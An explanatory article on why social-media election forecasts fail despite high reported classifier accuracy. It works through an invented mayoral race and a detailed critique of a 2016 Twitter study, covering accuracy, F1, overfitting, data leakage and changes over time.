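# Why election predictions from social media fail: high test accuracy and the 2016 US presidential race

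## How does a forecast get from posts to votes?

Election forecasting from social media means estimating how people will vote from what they write online. Most of the research uses Twitter (now X), which for years let anyone collect a sample of its public posts for free. Researchers were drawn to it because it was cheaper and faster than polling. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues noted in *From Tweets to Polls* (2010) that a telephone poll of a thousand Americans easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. They collected a billion tweets through Twitter's interface.

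Many of these studies train a computer model to recognise which candidate a post favours, and many report high accuracy. But their election forecasts have often been poor. *And the Winner is* (Tunggawan and Soelistio, 2016) reported 95.8% accuracy for a model that wrongly predicted both 2016 presidential nominees.

### An invented race for mayor

Suppose Marsh and Doyle are running for mayor, and a researcher wants to forecast the result from social media posts. She first chooses keywords and dates, collecting every post from the last four weeks that contains either surname. Searching for "Marsh" also returns posts about wetlands, and the search misses posts that use only a candidate's nickname. Gayo-Avello (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*, reviewed the first years of the field and found that researchers said very little about their keywords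 and that their collection periods ranged from one week to three years.

The search returns 62,000 posts. The researcher deletes adverts, duplicates and posts about wetlands, which leaves 50,000. Gayo-Avello's scheme would also have her keep only posts by likely voters, weight them so that young and old count as they do in the electorate, and remove bots and propaganda. Most of the studies he reviewed did no cleaning.

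Next she reads 1,000 posts picked at random and labels each one "for Marsh" or "for Doyle". She gives 800 of them to a classifier, a program that works out from labelled examples which words go with which label. She holds back the other 200 to test it. Of these, 120 favour Marsh and 80 favour Doyle. The classifier correctly labels 112 of the Marsh posts and 74 of the Doyle posts, so its accuracy is 186 out of 200, or 93%.

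Satisfied, she runs the classifier on the remaining 49,000 posts. It labels 59% of them "for Marsh". She treats this as Marsh's share of the vote and forecasts that Marsh will win, 59 to 41. On election day Doyle wins, 53 to 47.

The classifier was as accurate on these posts as it had been in the test. About 60% of the posts did favour Marsh, so a perfect classifier would have produced a forecast of 60 to 40, one point further from the actual result. The mistake came in the last step, which treated the share of posts as the share of voters and was never tested.

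### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of labelled posts that a classifier labels correctly. It is informative only when measured on held-out posts, which are not used in training. The guide *Cross-validation*, from the software library scikit-learn, explains that a model that repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on those examples and fail on any others. This is an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting features of past data that do not recur in new data. Milder cases are harder to spot. If one Doyle supporter ends every post with a picture of a tractor, the classifier may learn to treat tractors as evidence for Doyle, which is of no use once that person stops posting.

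A test on 200 posts also gives a rather rough estimate of accuracy, since another random 200 might have given 90% or 96%. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The researcher splits her 1,000 posts into ten parts, trains on nine, and tests on the tenth. She repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the ten results.

Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, imagine a million tweets of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that answers "not about pie" every time is right 99.99% of the time and finds none of the tweets anyone wanted. In politics the same thing can happen with a candidate whom nearly everyone online insults. Researchers therefore often report F1 as well, which combines precision (of the posts labelled "for Marsh",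 the share that really are) with recall (of the posts really for Marsh, the share that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the mayoral race, the classifier labelled 118 test posts "for Marsh", 112 of them correctly, so its precision is 112/118, or 0.95. The test set had 120 posts that were actually for Marsh, so recall is 112/120, or 0.93. F1 combines the two and is 0.94. It is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their plain average is, so high precision doesn't make up for low recall.

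All of these scores are about posts. To score the forecast itself, researchers mostly use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares. Our researcher was 12 points too high on Marsh and 12 too low on Doyle, so her MAE is 12, which can't be calculated from the 93%.

Mean absolute error (MAE) does not show whether a forecast named the right winner. Among the 2010 US Senate races in Gayo-Avello's review, a count of tweets predicted the winner in Kentucky with an MAE of 39.6 points, while another method predicted the wrong winner in California with an MAE of only 6.3. Checking only the winner is an even looser test. Gayo-Avello's own earlier model of the 2008 presidential election correctly had Barack Obama winning the country but wrongly had him winning Texas, so whether it succeeded depends on which result is checked.

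### Ways of counting

Our researcher trained a classifier, but the simplest method ignores what posts say. It counts mentions of each candidate and treats a candidate's share of mentions as their share of the vote. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) started this line of work by claiming that tweet counts matched the 2009 German election result. The method needs no labels or training, so it has no accuracy score. It also counts a post calling Marsh a crook as support for Marsh. Defenders answer that even bad publicity helps a candidate, an argument Gayo-Avello finds too simple to accept without question.

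Sentiment analysis labels a text as positive or negative, in its basic form by using a word list. O'Connor and colleagues used a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. They counted a tweet that mentioned the topic as positive if it contained any positive word and negative if it contained any negative word, so a tweet could be both. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. This ratio varied so much that they averaged it over a week or more. They acknowledged that the method made mistakes. For example, the list includes "will" as a mildly positive noun, as in "a strong will", so the program also counted thousands of tweets that used the verb.

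A trained classifier picks up its own word associations from labelled posts. Many of the election studies use a method called Naive Bayes, which gives each possible label a score:

score(label) = P(label) × P(word 1 | label) × P(word 2 | label) × …

P(label) is the share of training posts with that label, and P(word | label) is how often the word appears in posts with that label. The method picks the label with the highest score. If "potholes" is one word in 200 in the pro-Doyle training posts and one in 2,000 in the pro-Marsh ones, each "potholes" in a new post multiplies Doyle's score relative to Marsh's by ten. The method is called naive because it ignores word order and treats each word as independent of the rest. Large language models can now do the same job, either with further training on labelled posts or with a plain instruction, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Text Classification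 and Naive Bayes* (2025). But the forecast for Marsh would still have failed with better labels.

Jahanbakhsh and Moon (2014), in *The Predictive Power of Social Media*, studied the 2012 contest between Obama and Mitt Romney. They collected about 39 million tweets between 29 September and 16 November using keywords such as the candidates' names, labelled 989 of them by hand as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a Naive Bayes classifier. To call the states, they used the roughly 140,000 tweets that carried a location. In each state they divided the number of positive tweets about Obama by the number about Romney, did the same for negative tweets, and gave the state to Obama if the positive ratio was larger. In Florida the positive ratio was 1.12 and the negative ratio 1.49, so they gave the state to Romney, but Obama won it. In Georgia the ratios were 1.87 and 1.56, so they gave the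 state to Obama, but Romney won it. They were right in 38 of the 50 states, and Romney carried nine of the twelve they got wrong. Their rule for turning ratios into winners seems sensible, but it is a convention and does not rest on any measurement of how tweets relate to ballots.

The remaining approach does make such a measurement, by fitting the posts to polls. O'Connor and colleagues drew the straight line that best linked past poll results to past tweets:

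poll result = a × (sum of the last *k* days' sentiment ratios) + b

Here *a* and *b* are whatever numbers make the line fit best. For consumer confidence the fit was decent, with a correlation of 0.73 against Gallup's daily survey. For the 2008 presidential race, there was no significant correlation with the polls, according to Gayo-Avello. Fitting to polls can correct for posters who lean one way, because the polls include people who do not post. But it also makes the forecast partly a poll, so pollsters deserve some of the credit for any success.

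### From posts to voters

Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017), in *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, observe that posts and the event researchers want to forecast almost never affect each other directly. People link the two, because they take part in the world and write about it. A forecast from posts therefore needs assumptions about those people. Most of these assumptions have nothing to do with the classifier, so its held-out accuracy is the same whether or not they are true.

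- The people who post can vote in this election, and will. Only two of the studies in Gayo-Avello's review used locations to restrict their tweets to the place that was voting. A tweet about an American election, in English, may come from anywhere.
- They prefer the candidates in the same proportions as people who do not post. Around 2009 some 11% of Americans used Twitter, and those users were overwhelmingly young.
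- People who post a great deal prefer the same candidates as people who post a little, or else the researcher counts each person once. In the German sample of Tumasjan and colleagues the two most active groups of users wrote 44% of the tweets.
- Each post gives its writer's own view. Robots and campaign staff break this assumption, and so, less obviously, do ordinary users. Phillips and colleagues compare users to a network of sensors in which the sensors read one another's output, so that one wrong reading can spread.
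- Someone who praises a candidate will vote for that candidate.
- The classifier makes its mistakes evenly, so that neither side gains from them, or the researcher corrects for the difference.
- Neither the way people write nor what they think changes much between the labelled posts and election day.

In a US presidential election there is one more, since it matters where the voters live.

### The 2016 result

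American voters choose their president state by state. Each state has as many electors as members of Congress, and in 48 states and Washington, D.C., the candidate with the most votes wins all the electors, according to the US government's guide *Electoral College* (2026). A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to become president, and can get them while losing the national popular vote.

The parties first chose their nominees in a series of state primaries and caucuses. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination against many candidates, including Senators Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio and Ohio governor John Kasich. Hillary Clinton won the Democratic nomination, chiefly against Senator Bernie Sanders.

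In the general election on 8 November 2016, Clinton received 65,853,516 votes (48.2%) and Trump 62,984,825 (46.1%), according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). She led by 2.1 points. Some forecasters use the two-party share, which counts only the votes for these two candidates, and hers was 51.1%. But Trump won 304 electors to her 227, and seven electors voted for other people, according to the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results*. Three states that he won by less than a point each gave him his majority.

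| State | Electors | Trump's lead in votes | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 10 | 22,748 | 0.76 |
| Michigan | 16 | 10,704 | 0.22 |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | 44,292 | 0.72 |

Trump's leads in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin added up to 77,744 votes, out of nearly 137 million cast nationwide. Without those states' 46 electors he would have had 258, short of the 270 needed to win. A forecaster who got the national vote shares exactly right would have shown Clinton ahead. Predicting the next president would have required posts from particular states and estimates accurate to within a fraction of a point. Fewer than one in 200 of the tweets that Jahanbakhsh and Moon collected before the 2012 election carried a location.

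## What did the 95.8% accurate model predict for 2016?

Tunggawan and Soelistio kept each tweet's text and posting time, did not use location, and forecast the two nominations for the country as a whole. In *Analisis sentimen*, a bachelor's thesis at Universitas Multimedia Nusantara in Indonesia, Tunggawan (2016) set out to predict the candidates' standings on RealClearPolitics, a website that averages polls from different firms. The paper with Soelistio reports the same study and also predicts the next president.

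### Collecting and labelling the tweets

From 16 December 2015 to 29 February 2016, the researchers collected 371,264 tweets containing #Election2016. They chose it because it was the election's official hashtag and let them follow all the candidates with a single keyword. However, only a certain kind of Twitter user adds such a hashtag. They also collected few tweets from 20 to 26 January because they ran short of resources.

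Tunggawan and Soelistio deleted links and pictures, then removed every tweet that did not name a candidate, which was about 41% of the collection. This rule removed a tweet about small donors but kept a headline about both Clinton and Trump. Earlier researchers had also removed hashtags, mentions of other users and retweets (posts that repeat someone else's post). Tunggawan and Soelistio kept these to avoid changing what a tweet meant, and they hoped to show that simpler cleaning worked as well.

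Eleven annotators who understood English then read the tweets in return for a coursework grade or a souvenir. They picked the candidate each tweet was about and marked the tweet positive or negative. Anyone who could not understand a tweet, or could not connect it to one candidate, chose "not clear". Five annotators read the tweets up to 19 January, three read those from 27 January to 2 February, and three read those from 3 to 9 February. The final label for each tweet was the one its annotators chose most often.

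Tunggawan and Soelistio dropped the "not clear" tweets, leaving 33,708 labelled tweets to train on. This made the test easier, because it included only tweets that people had been able to label. The remaining tweets were also unevenly spread among the candidates. Trump had 10,113, Sanders 9,224 and Clinton 7,672, together 80% of the total, while Jim Gilmore, a former governor of Virginia, had 35.

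### Fifteen classifiers

The model used a separate Naive Bayes classifier for each of 15 candidates, three Democrats and twelve Republicans. Each classifier only labeled tweets about its candidate as positive or negative, by comparing two scores.

Take a tweet about Sanders with two telling words, "win" and "socialist". Suppose 90% of the training tweets about him are positive. Suppose also that "win" is one word in 100 in the positive tweets and one in 200 in the negative ones, while "socialist" is one in 500 in the positive tweets and one in 50 in the negative ones. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

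positive: 0.9 × 1/100 × 1/500 = 0.000018

negative: 0.1 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.000010

The classifier labels the tweet positive. If only 40% of the training tweets had been positive, the same two words would give 0.000008 for positive and 0.000060 for negative, and the label would change to negative. So the label depends on both the words in the tweet and how many of the training tweets about that candidate were positive.

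### The test scores

The 15 classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.96 in ten-fold cross-validation. F1 is usually calculated only for the positive label, so Tunggawan and Soelistio also calculated it for the negative label, where it averaged 0.906.

| Candidate | Labelled tweets | Accuracy | F1, positive tweets | F1, negative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 7,672 | 95.3% | 0.941 | 0.960 |
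| Sanders | 9,224 | 98.2% | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Trump | 10,113 | 95.0% | 0.945 | 0.954 |
| Huckabee | 88 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 95.8% is an unweighted average of the candidates' classifiers, so the 88 tweets about Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, count as much as the 10,113 about Trump. Weighting each classifier by its number of tweets gives 96.1%, so the difference is small. The scores for minor candidates are very rough because they had so few tweets. For example, cutting Gilmore's 35 tweets into ten parts leaves three or four in each. In some of the parts the classifiers gave every tweet the same label, and for Chris Christie, the governor of New Jersey, this made it impossible to calculate F1.

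Accuracy and F1 together also show roughly how many of the labelled tweets were positive. The F1 formula can be rewritten as

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + mistakes)

The classifier for tweets about Clinton made 47 mistakes per 1,000 tweets. With an F1 of 0.941, it must have correctly labelled about 375 of every 1,000 tweets as positive, so between 375 and 422 were actually positive. The same calculation gives 430 to 480 for Trump and about 900 for Sanders. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over ten parts of the data.

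A program that labelled every Sanders tweet positive would have been right about 90% of the time, so 98.2% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Always answering "negative" would have scored only around 60% for Clinton and 55% for Trump, so a score of 95% means that the classifiers had learned a good deal about these tweets.

In the thesis, Tunggawan decided in advance that 59% would count as good accuracy, because Hao Wang and colleagues had reached that score in 2012 with tweets about that year's candidates. But they used four labels (positive, negative, neutral and unsure), and 56% of their training tweets were negative, so always answering "negative" would have scored nearly as well. It is much easier to beat 59% with two labels and no unclear tweets.

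### The forecast

To make their forecast, Tunggawan and Soelistio ran the classifiers on tweets from 3 to 9 February 2016. The Iowa caucuses had opened the voting on 1 February, and the New Hampshire primary was on 9 February. They counted the positive tweets about each candidate, treated the count as a measure of how likely the candidate was to be nominated, and ranked each party's candidates by it. They ignored negative tweets, so a candidate could come first by being talked about a lot.

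| Candidate | Positive tweets | Forecast rank | Poll rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats** | | | | |
| Bernie Sanders | 3,335 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Martin O'Malley | 14 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Republicans** | | | | |
| Ted Cruz | 1,432 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Marco Rubio | 1,239 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rand Paul | 645 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Rick Santorum | 186 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| John Kasich | 133 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
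| Carly Fiorina | 88 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Mike Huckabee | 11 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Jim Gilmore | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Jeb Bush | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben Carson | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Chris Christie | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The model predicted that Sanders would win the Democratic nomination and Cruz the Republican one. Because Sanders had the most positive tweets, the paper also predicted that he would become president. Clinton and Trump, who won the nominations, had no positive tweets.

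Those two zeros are stranger than the wrong winners. The annotators had found roughly 3,000 positive tweets about Clinton and more than 4,000 about Trump in the preceding weeks. Even if every tweet about Clinton in the forecast week had been hostile, a classifier that was wrong about 5% of the time should have labelled a few of them positive by mistake. Unless hardly anyone mentioned her in the week of the New Hampshire primary, the classifiers were not working as they had in the test. The paper's test on later tweets also found a large drop in accuracy.

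The ranking also included people who were no longer running. O'Malley, a former governor of Maryland, came second among the Democrats with 14 tweets. Paul and Santorum came third and fourth among the Republicans. None of the three was a choice in the national poll of 2 to 4 February reported in Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Republicans Want Trump, but Rubio Is Best in November* (2016).

That poll makes the choice of Sanders look more reasonable. Clinton had 44% among Democrats and Sanders 42%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, and the pollsters called the race tied. In hypothetical general election matchups, Sanders led Trump by ten points and Clinton led him by five. The Republican race was less close, with Trump at 31% and Cruz at 22%. The RealClearPolitics average, listed in Heavy's *GOP Polls for Feb. 16* (2016), had Trump at 29%, Cruz at 21% and Rubio at 20.3%.

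Quinnipiac University also asked voters of all parties whether they had a favourable opinion of each candidate, and the answers look quite different from the voting figures:

| Candidate | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 44% | 35% |
| Rubio | 42% | 28% |
| Cruz | 36% | 42% |
| Clinton | 39% | 56% |
| Trump | 34% | 59% |

The three candidates the classifiers ranked highest, Sanders, Rubio and Cruz, had the best balance of opinion, and the two they ranked lowest, Clinton and Trump, had the worst. A count of positive tweets seems closer to a measure of how well the public likes a candidate than of how a party's own voters will vote. Among Republicans, Trump was both the most popular choice for the nomination and the candidate most people said they would definitely not support, so even classifiers that made no mistakes might have ranked him too low.

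### Where the 54.8% comes from

Tunggawan and Soelistio scored the forecast against the polls on RealClearPolitics and not against the primaries. They took the gap between each candidate's forecast rank and poll rank, and averaged the gaps within each party. For the Democrats the gaps add up to 4, which over three candidates gives 1.33. For the Republicans they add up to 20, which over twelve gives 1.67. They then divided each average by the number of candidates still in the race, which they put at two Democrats and seven Republicans, took the mean of the two results and subtracted it from one:

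Democrats: 1.33 / 2 = 0.667

Republicans: 1.67 / 7 = 0.238

"prediction accuracy": 1 − (0.667 + 0.238) / 2 = 0.548

The 54.8% can't be compared with the 95.8% because it isn't the share of anything that the classifiers got right. It also depends heavily on the divisor. Dividing by the number of candidates ranked (three and twelve) would have raised it to 70.8% without changing the forecast.

The Democratic ranking was as wrong as it could be on this measure. Of the six possible orders of three candidates, one has rank gaps from the polls that add up to 0, two have gaps that add up to 2, and three, including the forecast, have gaps that add up to 4. A random order would therefore have done just as badly half the time and better the other half. The formula still gives the worst possible order 1 − 0.667, or 33%, so any forecast would get part of the 54.8%.

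The Republican figure looks better partly because of ties. The classifiers labeled no tweets about Bush, Carson, Christie or Trump as positive, so the four shared ninth place. The poll ranking ended at eighth, so Tunggawan and Soelistio moved all four up to eighth. This reduced the error for each by one place, and without it the score would have been 52.4%. Five candidates, including Carson and Christie, also tied for eighth and last place in the polls, so the predictions for those two counted as exactly right.

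It is fairer to give tied candidates the average of the places they fill. The four candidates with no positive tweets fill places nine to twelve, so each ranks 10.5. The five tied at the bottom of the polls each rank 10. Trump's gap then grows from 7 to 9.5 and Paul's from 5 to 7, the Republican average rises from 1.67 to 2.67, and the score falls to 47.6%.

The poll ranks also seem to have Santorum and Carson swapped. They put Santorum fourth and Carson joint last, but in the Quinnipiac poll Carson was fourth with 6% and Santorum was not listed. Swapping them back, and otherwise keeping to the paper's method, gives a Republican average of 2.33 and a score of exactly 50%.

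Tunggawan and Soelistio give the same forecast a much lower score, 26.7% against RealClearPolitics, in the abstract of the version for an October 2016 conference. Tunggawan's thesis has the same figure. It is probably the share of candidates whose forecast rank exactly matched their poll rank, since 4 out of 15 is 26.7%. The four are Santorum, Gilmore, Carson and Christie, none of whom came close to being nominated. Correcting the slip would remove the matches for Santorum and Carson, leaving 2 out of 15.

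All of these scores are higher when predictions match the polls, which already had Clinton and Trump in first place. Anyone who copied the RealClearPolitics ranking in early February would have named both nominees.

### The authors' explanation

The paper went online in November 2016, months after both parties had settled on their nominees. Trump had been the only Republican left since early May. The text still describes the election as under way and allows that the predicted nominees might become president, though neither Cruz nor Sanders could by then. The abstract of the conference version likewise says the method's true forecasting ability will be seen once the election is over. But Tunggawan and Soelistio published a forecast that had visibly failed, without adjusting the method until it named the right people. They called its score "not good enough" and ended their discussion by admitting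 that Twitter might be no use for predicting polls.

They ruled out a shortage of training data because Huckabee's classifier scored 100% after training on fewer than a hundred tweets, while Trump's, trained on more than ten thousand, was among the weaker ones. The comparison is not very strong, since a perfect score on 88 tweets could easily be luck. But thousands of tweets had not produced a single positive one for Clinton, and it is hard to see how more would have.

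In the thesis, Tunggawan offers four possible reasons for the failure. One is that the simple cleaning left in words such as prepositions and pronouns, which reveal little about opinion. Another is that the annotators, who were not from the United States, may have misread tweets or not known some of the terms in them. Cross-validation would not have caught these mistakes because the test labels came from the same annotators, so a classifier that reproduced their misreadings would have scored well.

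Third, Tunggawan suspects the method itself and suggests trying another kind of classifier, such as a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The earlier work that Tunggawan reviews gives little reason to expect a large improvement. In 2015 Delenn Chin and colleagues sorted tweets about the 2016 candidates into five emotions and got 49.2% accuracy with a support vector machine and 49.0% with Naive Bayes.

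The fourth possibility is that Twitter cannot predict polls whatever the method. Tunggawan also compared the polls with the number of positive tweets about each candidate and with how much people tweeted about them. Neither predicted the polls well enough, and Tunggawan agrees with Gayo-Avello and colleagues, who had argued in 2011 that Twitter could not do so. For future studies, Tunggawan recommends counting one tweet per user, on the principle of one man, one vote, and selecting users by location and estimated age. A better classifier would not make these changes, because they concern whose tweets get counted.

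The thesis lists the recency of the training data as another possible cause. The training tweets ran up to 2 February, the day before the forecast week began, so they were recent. But the classifiers had never been tested on a later week before they were used to forecast one.

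## Why did the test score not carry over to new posts?

Tunggawan and Soelistio tested their classifiers on later tweets, but only to find out whether more training data would help. They trained the classifiers on the first 1,000 labelled tweets and had them label the next 4,000, then repeated this with larger training sets. Average accuracy was 55.85% with 1,000 training tweets and 65.75% with 33,000, the latter still 30 points below the 95.8% from cross-validation.

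A shortage of training data cannot explain that gap. The classifiers were trained on nine tenths of the tweets, about 30,300, in cross-validation, and on slightly more in the last of the later tests. According to the paper's dates, only 33,708 labelled tweets came from before the forecast week, so most of the 4,000 tweets in that last test must have come from the forecast week. An accuracy of about 66% is therefore the best estimate of how well the classifiers worked on the tweets used for the forecast.

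Accuracy also varied widely between candidates, with a standard deviation of 27.79 points. Since no classifier can score above 100%, that much spread around an average of 65.75% means at least one scored below 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some of the spread is luck. Gilmore had 35 of the 33,708 labelled tweets, so 4,000 tweets would include roughly four about him, and one mistake would move his score by 25 points. But luck should raise some scores and lower others, so it would not lower the average by 30 points.

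### What each test can find

Three problems could each produce a drop like this, and a different test exposes each one.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The classifier relies on accidents of the training posts | Score it on held-out posts from the same weeks by people who are not in the training set |
| Leakage | Test posts are copies of training posts, or come from the same people | Keep all copies, and all of one person's posts, on the same side of the split, and see how far the score falls |
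| Change over time | People start writing about other things, or in another way | Train on earlier posts and test on later ones |

Leakage between the training and test sets can hide overfitting. In the invented mayoral race, the classifier could overfit by learning to treat one Doyle supporter's tractor pictures as evidence for Doyle. If the researcher splits that supporter's posts at random, some go into the training set and some into the test set, so the overfitting raises the test score and goes undetected. Tunggawan and Soelistio used only the text and time of each tweet, so nothing in their method kept one person's tweets in the same set.

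### Folds that mix dates

Suppose Marsh promises a new bridge in the second week of the campaign, and nine in ten posts that mention the bridge favour Marsh. In the fourth week the cost comes out, and eight in ten posts about the bridge now favour Doyle. A classifier trained on the first three weeks would wrongly label most of the fourth week's bridge posts "for Marsh". In cross-validation with random folds, the training posts include some from the fourth week, so the classifier learns how people wrote about the bridge after the news, which it couldn't do in a real forecast.

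Tunggawan and Soelistio do not state whether they shuffled their tweets before dividing them into ten folds. If they did, every fold had tweets from the same days as the training tweets. If they kept the tweets in chronological order, each fold was a block of days, and only the last fold tested the classifiers on tweets posted after all their training tweets.

The same election provides direct evidence that the age of the training data mattered. Ebrahimi, Yazdavar and Sheth (2017) followed the race as it happened, with a classifier for each candidate, and described the work in *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events*. They trained the first version on 10,000 tweets labelled before the party conventions of July 2016, and it did "quite poorly" during and after them. A method that worked one day could be useless the next, after a debate or a scandal, so they labelled new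 tweets and retrained every few days. Sheth had co-founded the company that licensed the system, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Other research on political and news text has more mixed results. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023) compares random splits with splits by date on several collections of tweets for and against vaccines. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) makes the same comparison with newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty. It trains two language models, Longformer and Llama 3.1, and tests them on articles from 2006 to 2012.

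| Texts | Score | Random split | Later texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine tweets, Cotfas collection | Accuracy | 85.1% | 79.3% |
| Vaccine tweets, Poddar collection | Accuracy | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| Vaccine tweets, Mu collection | Accuracy | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| Vaccine tweets, Di collection | Accuracy | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| News articles, Longformer | F1 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| News articles, Llama 3.1 | F1 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

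Only the first row shows a real drop. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026), a study of the positions people take in online posts, likewise found no steady trend in its classifier's F1 over time. But in *Read My Lips* (2018), which predicted politicians' parties from their speeches in the US Congress, scores fell roughly in line with the time between the training and test sessions. The researchers suggest that some words become associated with a different party over the years. Naive Bayes was among the steadiest of the four methods in that study.

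Large language models bring a further difficulty, because their training data may include the outcome they are asked to predict. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted votes at the United Nations. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each possible answer) was 0.675 for cases from before its training data ended and 0.528 for later ones. The drop could be due to changes in world politics, or to the training data including information about the earlier votes. GPT-4o predicted whether draft resolutions would pass about equally well in both periods.

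A test on later texts can also miss a serious fault. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of true and fake news articles, mostly about US politics, on which classifiers regularly score 99%. All the true articles came from Reuters, and all the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognise Reuters' house style, which hardly changed over the period, so their scores barely dropped on later articles. When Verma trained the best simple classifier on some topics and tested it on others, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of that fall came from a change in the mix of true and fake articles, and F1 was 0.94 with the original mix restored.

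Verma then tried the classifiers on short political statements from a different collection. None of them matched the 56% accuracy of always answering "real". A larger neural model did better than the simple one on held-out articles from the topics it had trained on, with an F1 of 0.9995, but worse on the new topics, with an F1 of 0.26.

A test has to differ from the training data in the same way the forecast will. Newspapers write about the economy in much the same way for decades, and Reuters keeps its style. But Tunggawan and Soelistio's forecast week led up to the New Hampshire primary, and the candidates and the news were changing daily.

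### Copies of the same tweet

Tunggawan and Soelistio kept retweets, which are copies of other tweets. They also deleted links, which makes tweets that share the same article with only its headline identical. If they shuffled the tweets into ten random folds, a tweet with one copy had a 90% chance of having that copy in the training data when the classifier labelled it. A tweet with two copies had a 99% chance of having at least one there.

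The classifiers therefore probably labelled many tweets that were also in their training data. Tunggawan and Soelistio did not test for this, and the effect on their score is hard to guess. In the vaccine study, random splits put similar or identical tweets in both the training and the test set, because people write similar tweets at about the same time. The same problem has occurred in research on rumours. One of the collections in *It's about Time* (2023) has ten similar posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, and a random split put six in the training set and four in the test set.

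Copies of test posts in the training set may matter less than they seem to. In Verma's collection, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, yet removing all duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) added copies to about two thousand datasets and compared six methods. Naive Bayes gained least from the copies, and decision trees, which can memorise individual examples, gained most. The study used tabular data and leaves open whether the results hold for text. The mechanism should be similar, though, because Naive Bayes uses word counts from all the training posts, which one more copy barely changes, although hundreds of copies of a tweet would change them more.

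Leakage is common outside election research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathered reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security. Together the reviews had found errors in 329 papers, and leakage turned up in every field. By mid-2024, according to Roth, Kapoor and Narayanan's running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

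Some of the cases Kapoor and Narayanan describe are simple, such as testing a model on its own training data or leaving duplicates in. Others involve information that would not be available in practice, as when one study predicted who had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan use the word leakage broadly, so they also count test data that predates the training data, test cases from the same people as the training cases, and test data unlike the population that a claim is about. The 2016 tweet study probably had all of these.

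They also looked closely at civil war prediction, where researchers had claimed that complex models were far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, tested on held-out data, and shared all their code and data. Four of these had errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models did better. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

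One of the four papers on predicting war filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which passed information between the two. Two more papers reused the resulting dataset. The fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other paper, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace.

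None of these mistakes was visible in the papers' text, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to work through the code. They propose that researchers fill in a form explaining why the test data could not have influenced training, why each input is legitimate, and why the test data resemble the cases they make claims about. Researchers who forecast an election from tweets would then have to explain how a test on hashtag users before February applies to the electorate in November.

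Researchers can also cause leakage by choosing a model by its test score, which produced Roth's largest effects at ordinary sample sizes. Picking the best of ten models this way raised AUC by 0.04 on average and inflated the score in 92% of the datasets. Tunggawan and Soelistio reported only one kind of classifier, so this probably contributed little to their 95.8% accuracy.

### Tests on the easy cases

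Tunggawan and Soelistio left unclear tweets out of their test, but a forecaster has no annotators to remove them from new posts, where they are common. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that about 48% of their tweets named both Clinton and Trump, and in such tweets praise for one is often an insult to the other. They kept neutral tweets as a third label and removed retweets and near-copies. Their best traditional classifier for Clinton had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for Tunggawan and Soelistio's. The two studies used different tweets and different numbers of labels, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much the easier test raised the score.

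Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same mistake in autism research, where a study left out borderline cases, which doctors find hardest to diagnose. Leaving out hard cases sometimes has only a small effect. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used a language model to sort politicians' tweets into nine topics and compared its answers with those of two human coders. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the 173 tweets where the coders agreed with each other, the model's kappa was 0.80. With the 31 disputed tweets included, it was 0.78 against one coder and 0.71 against the other.

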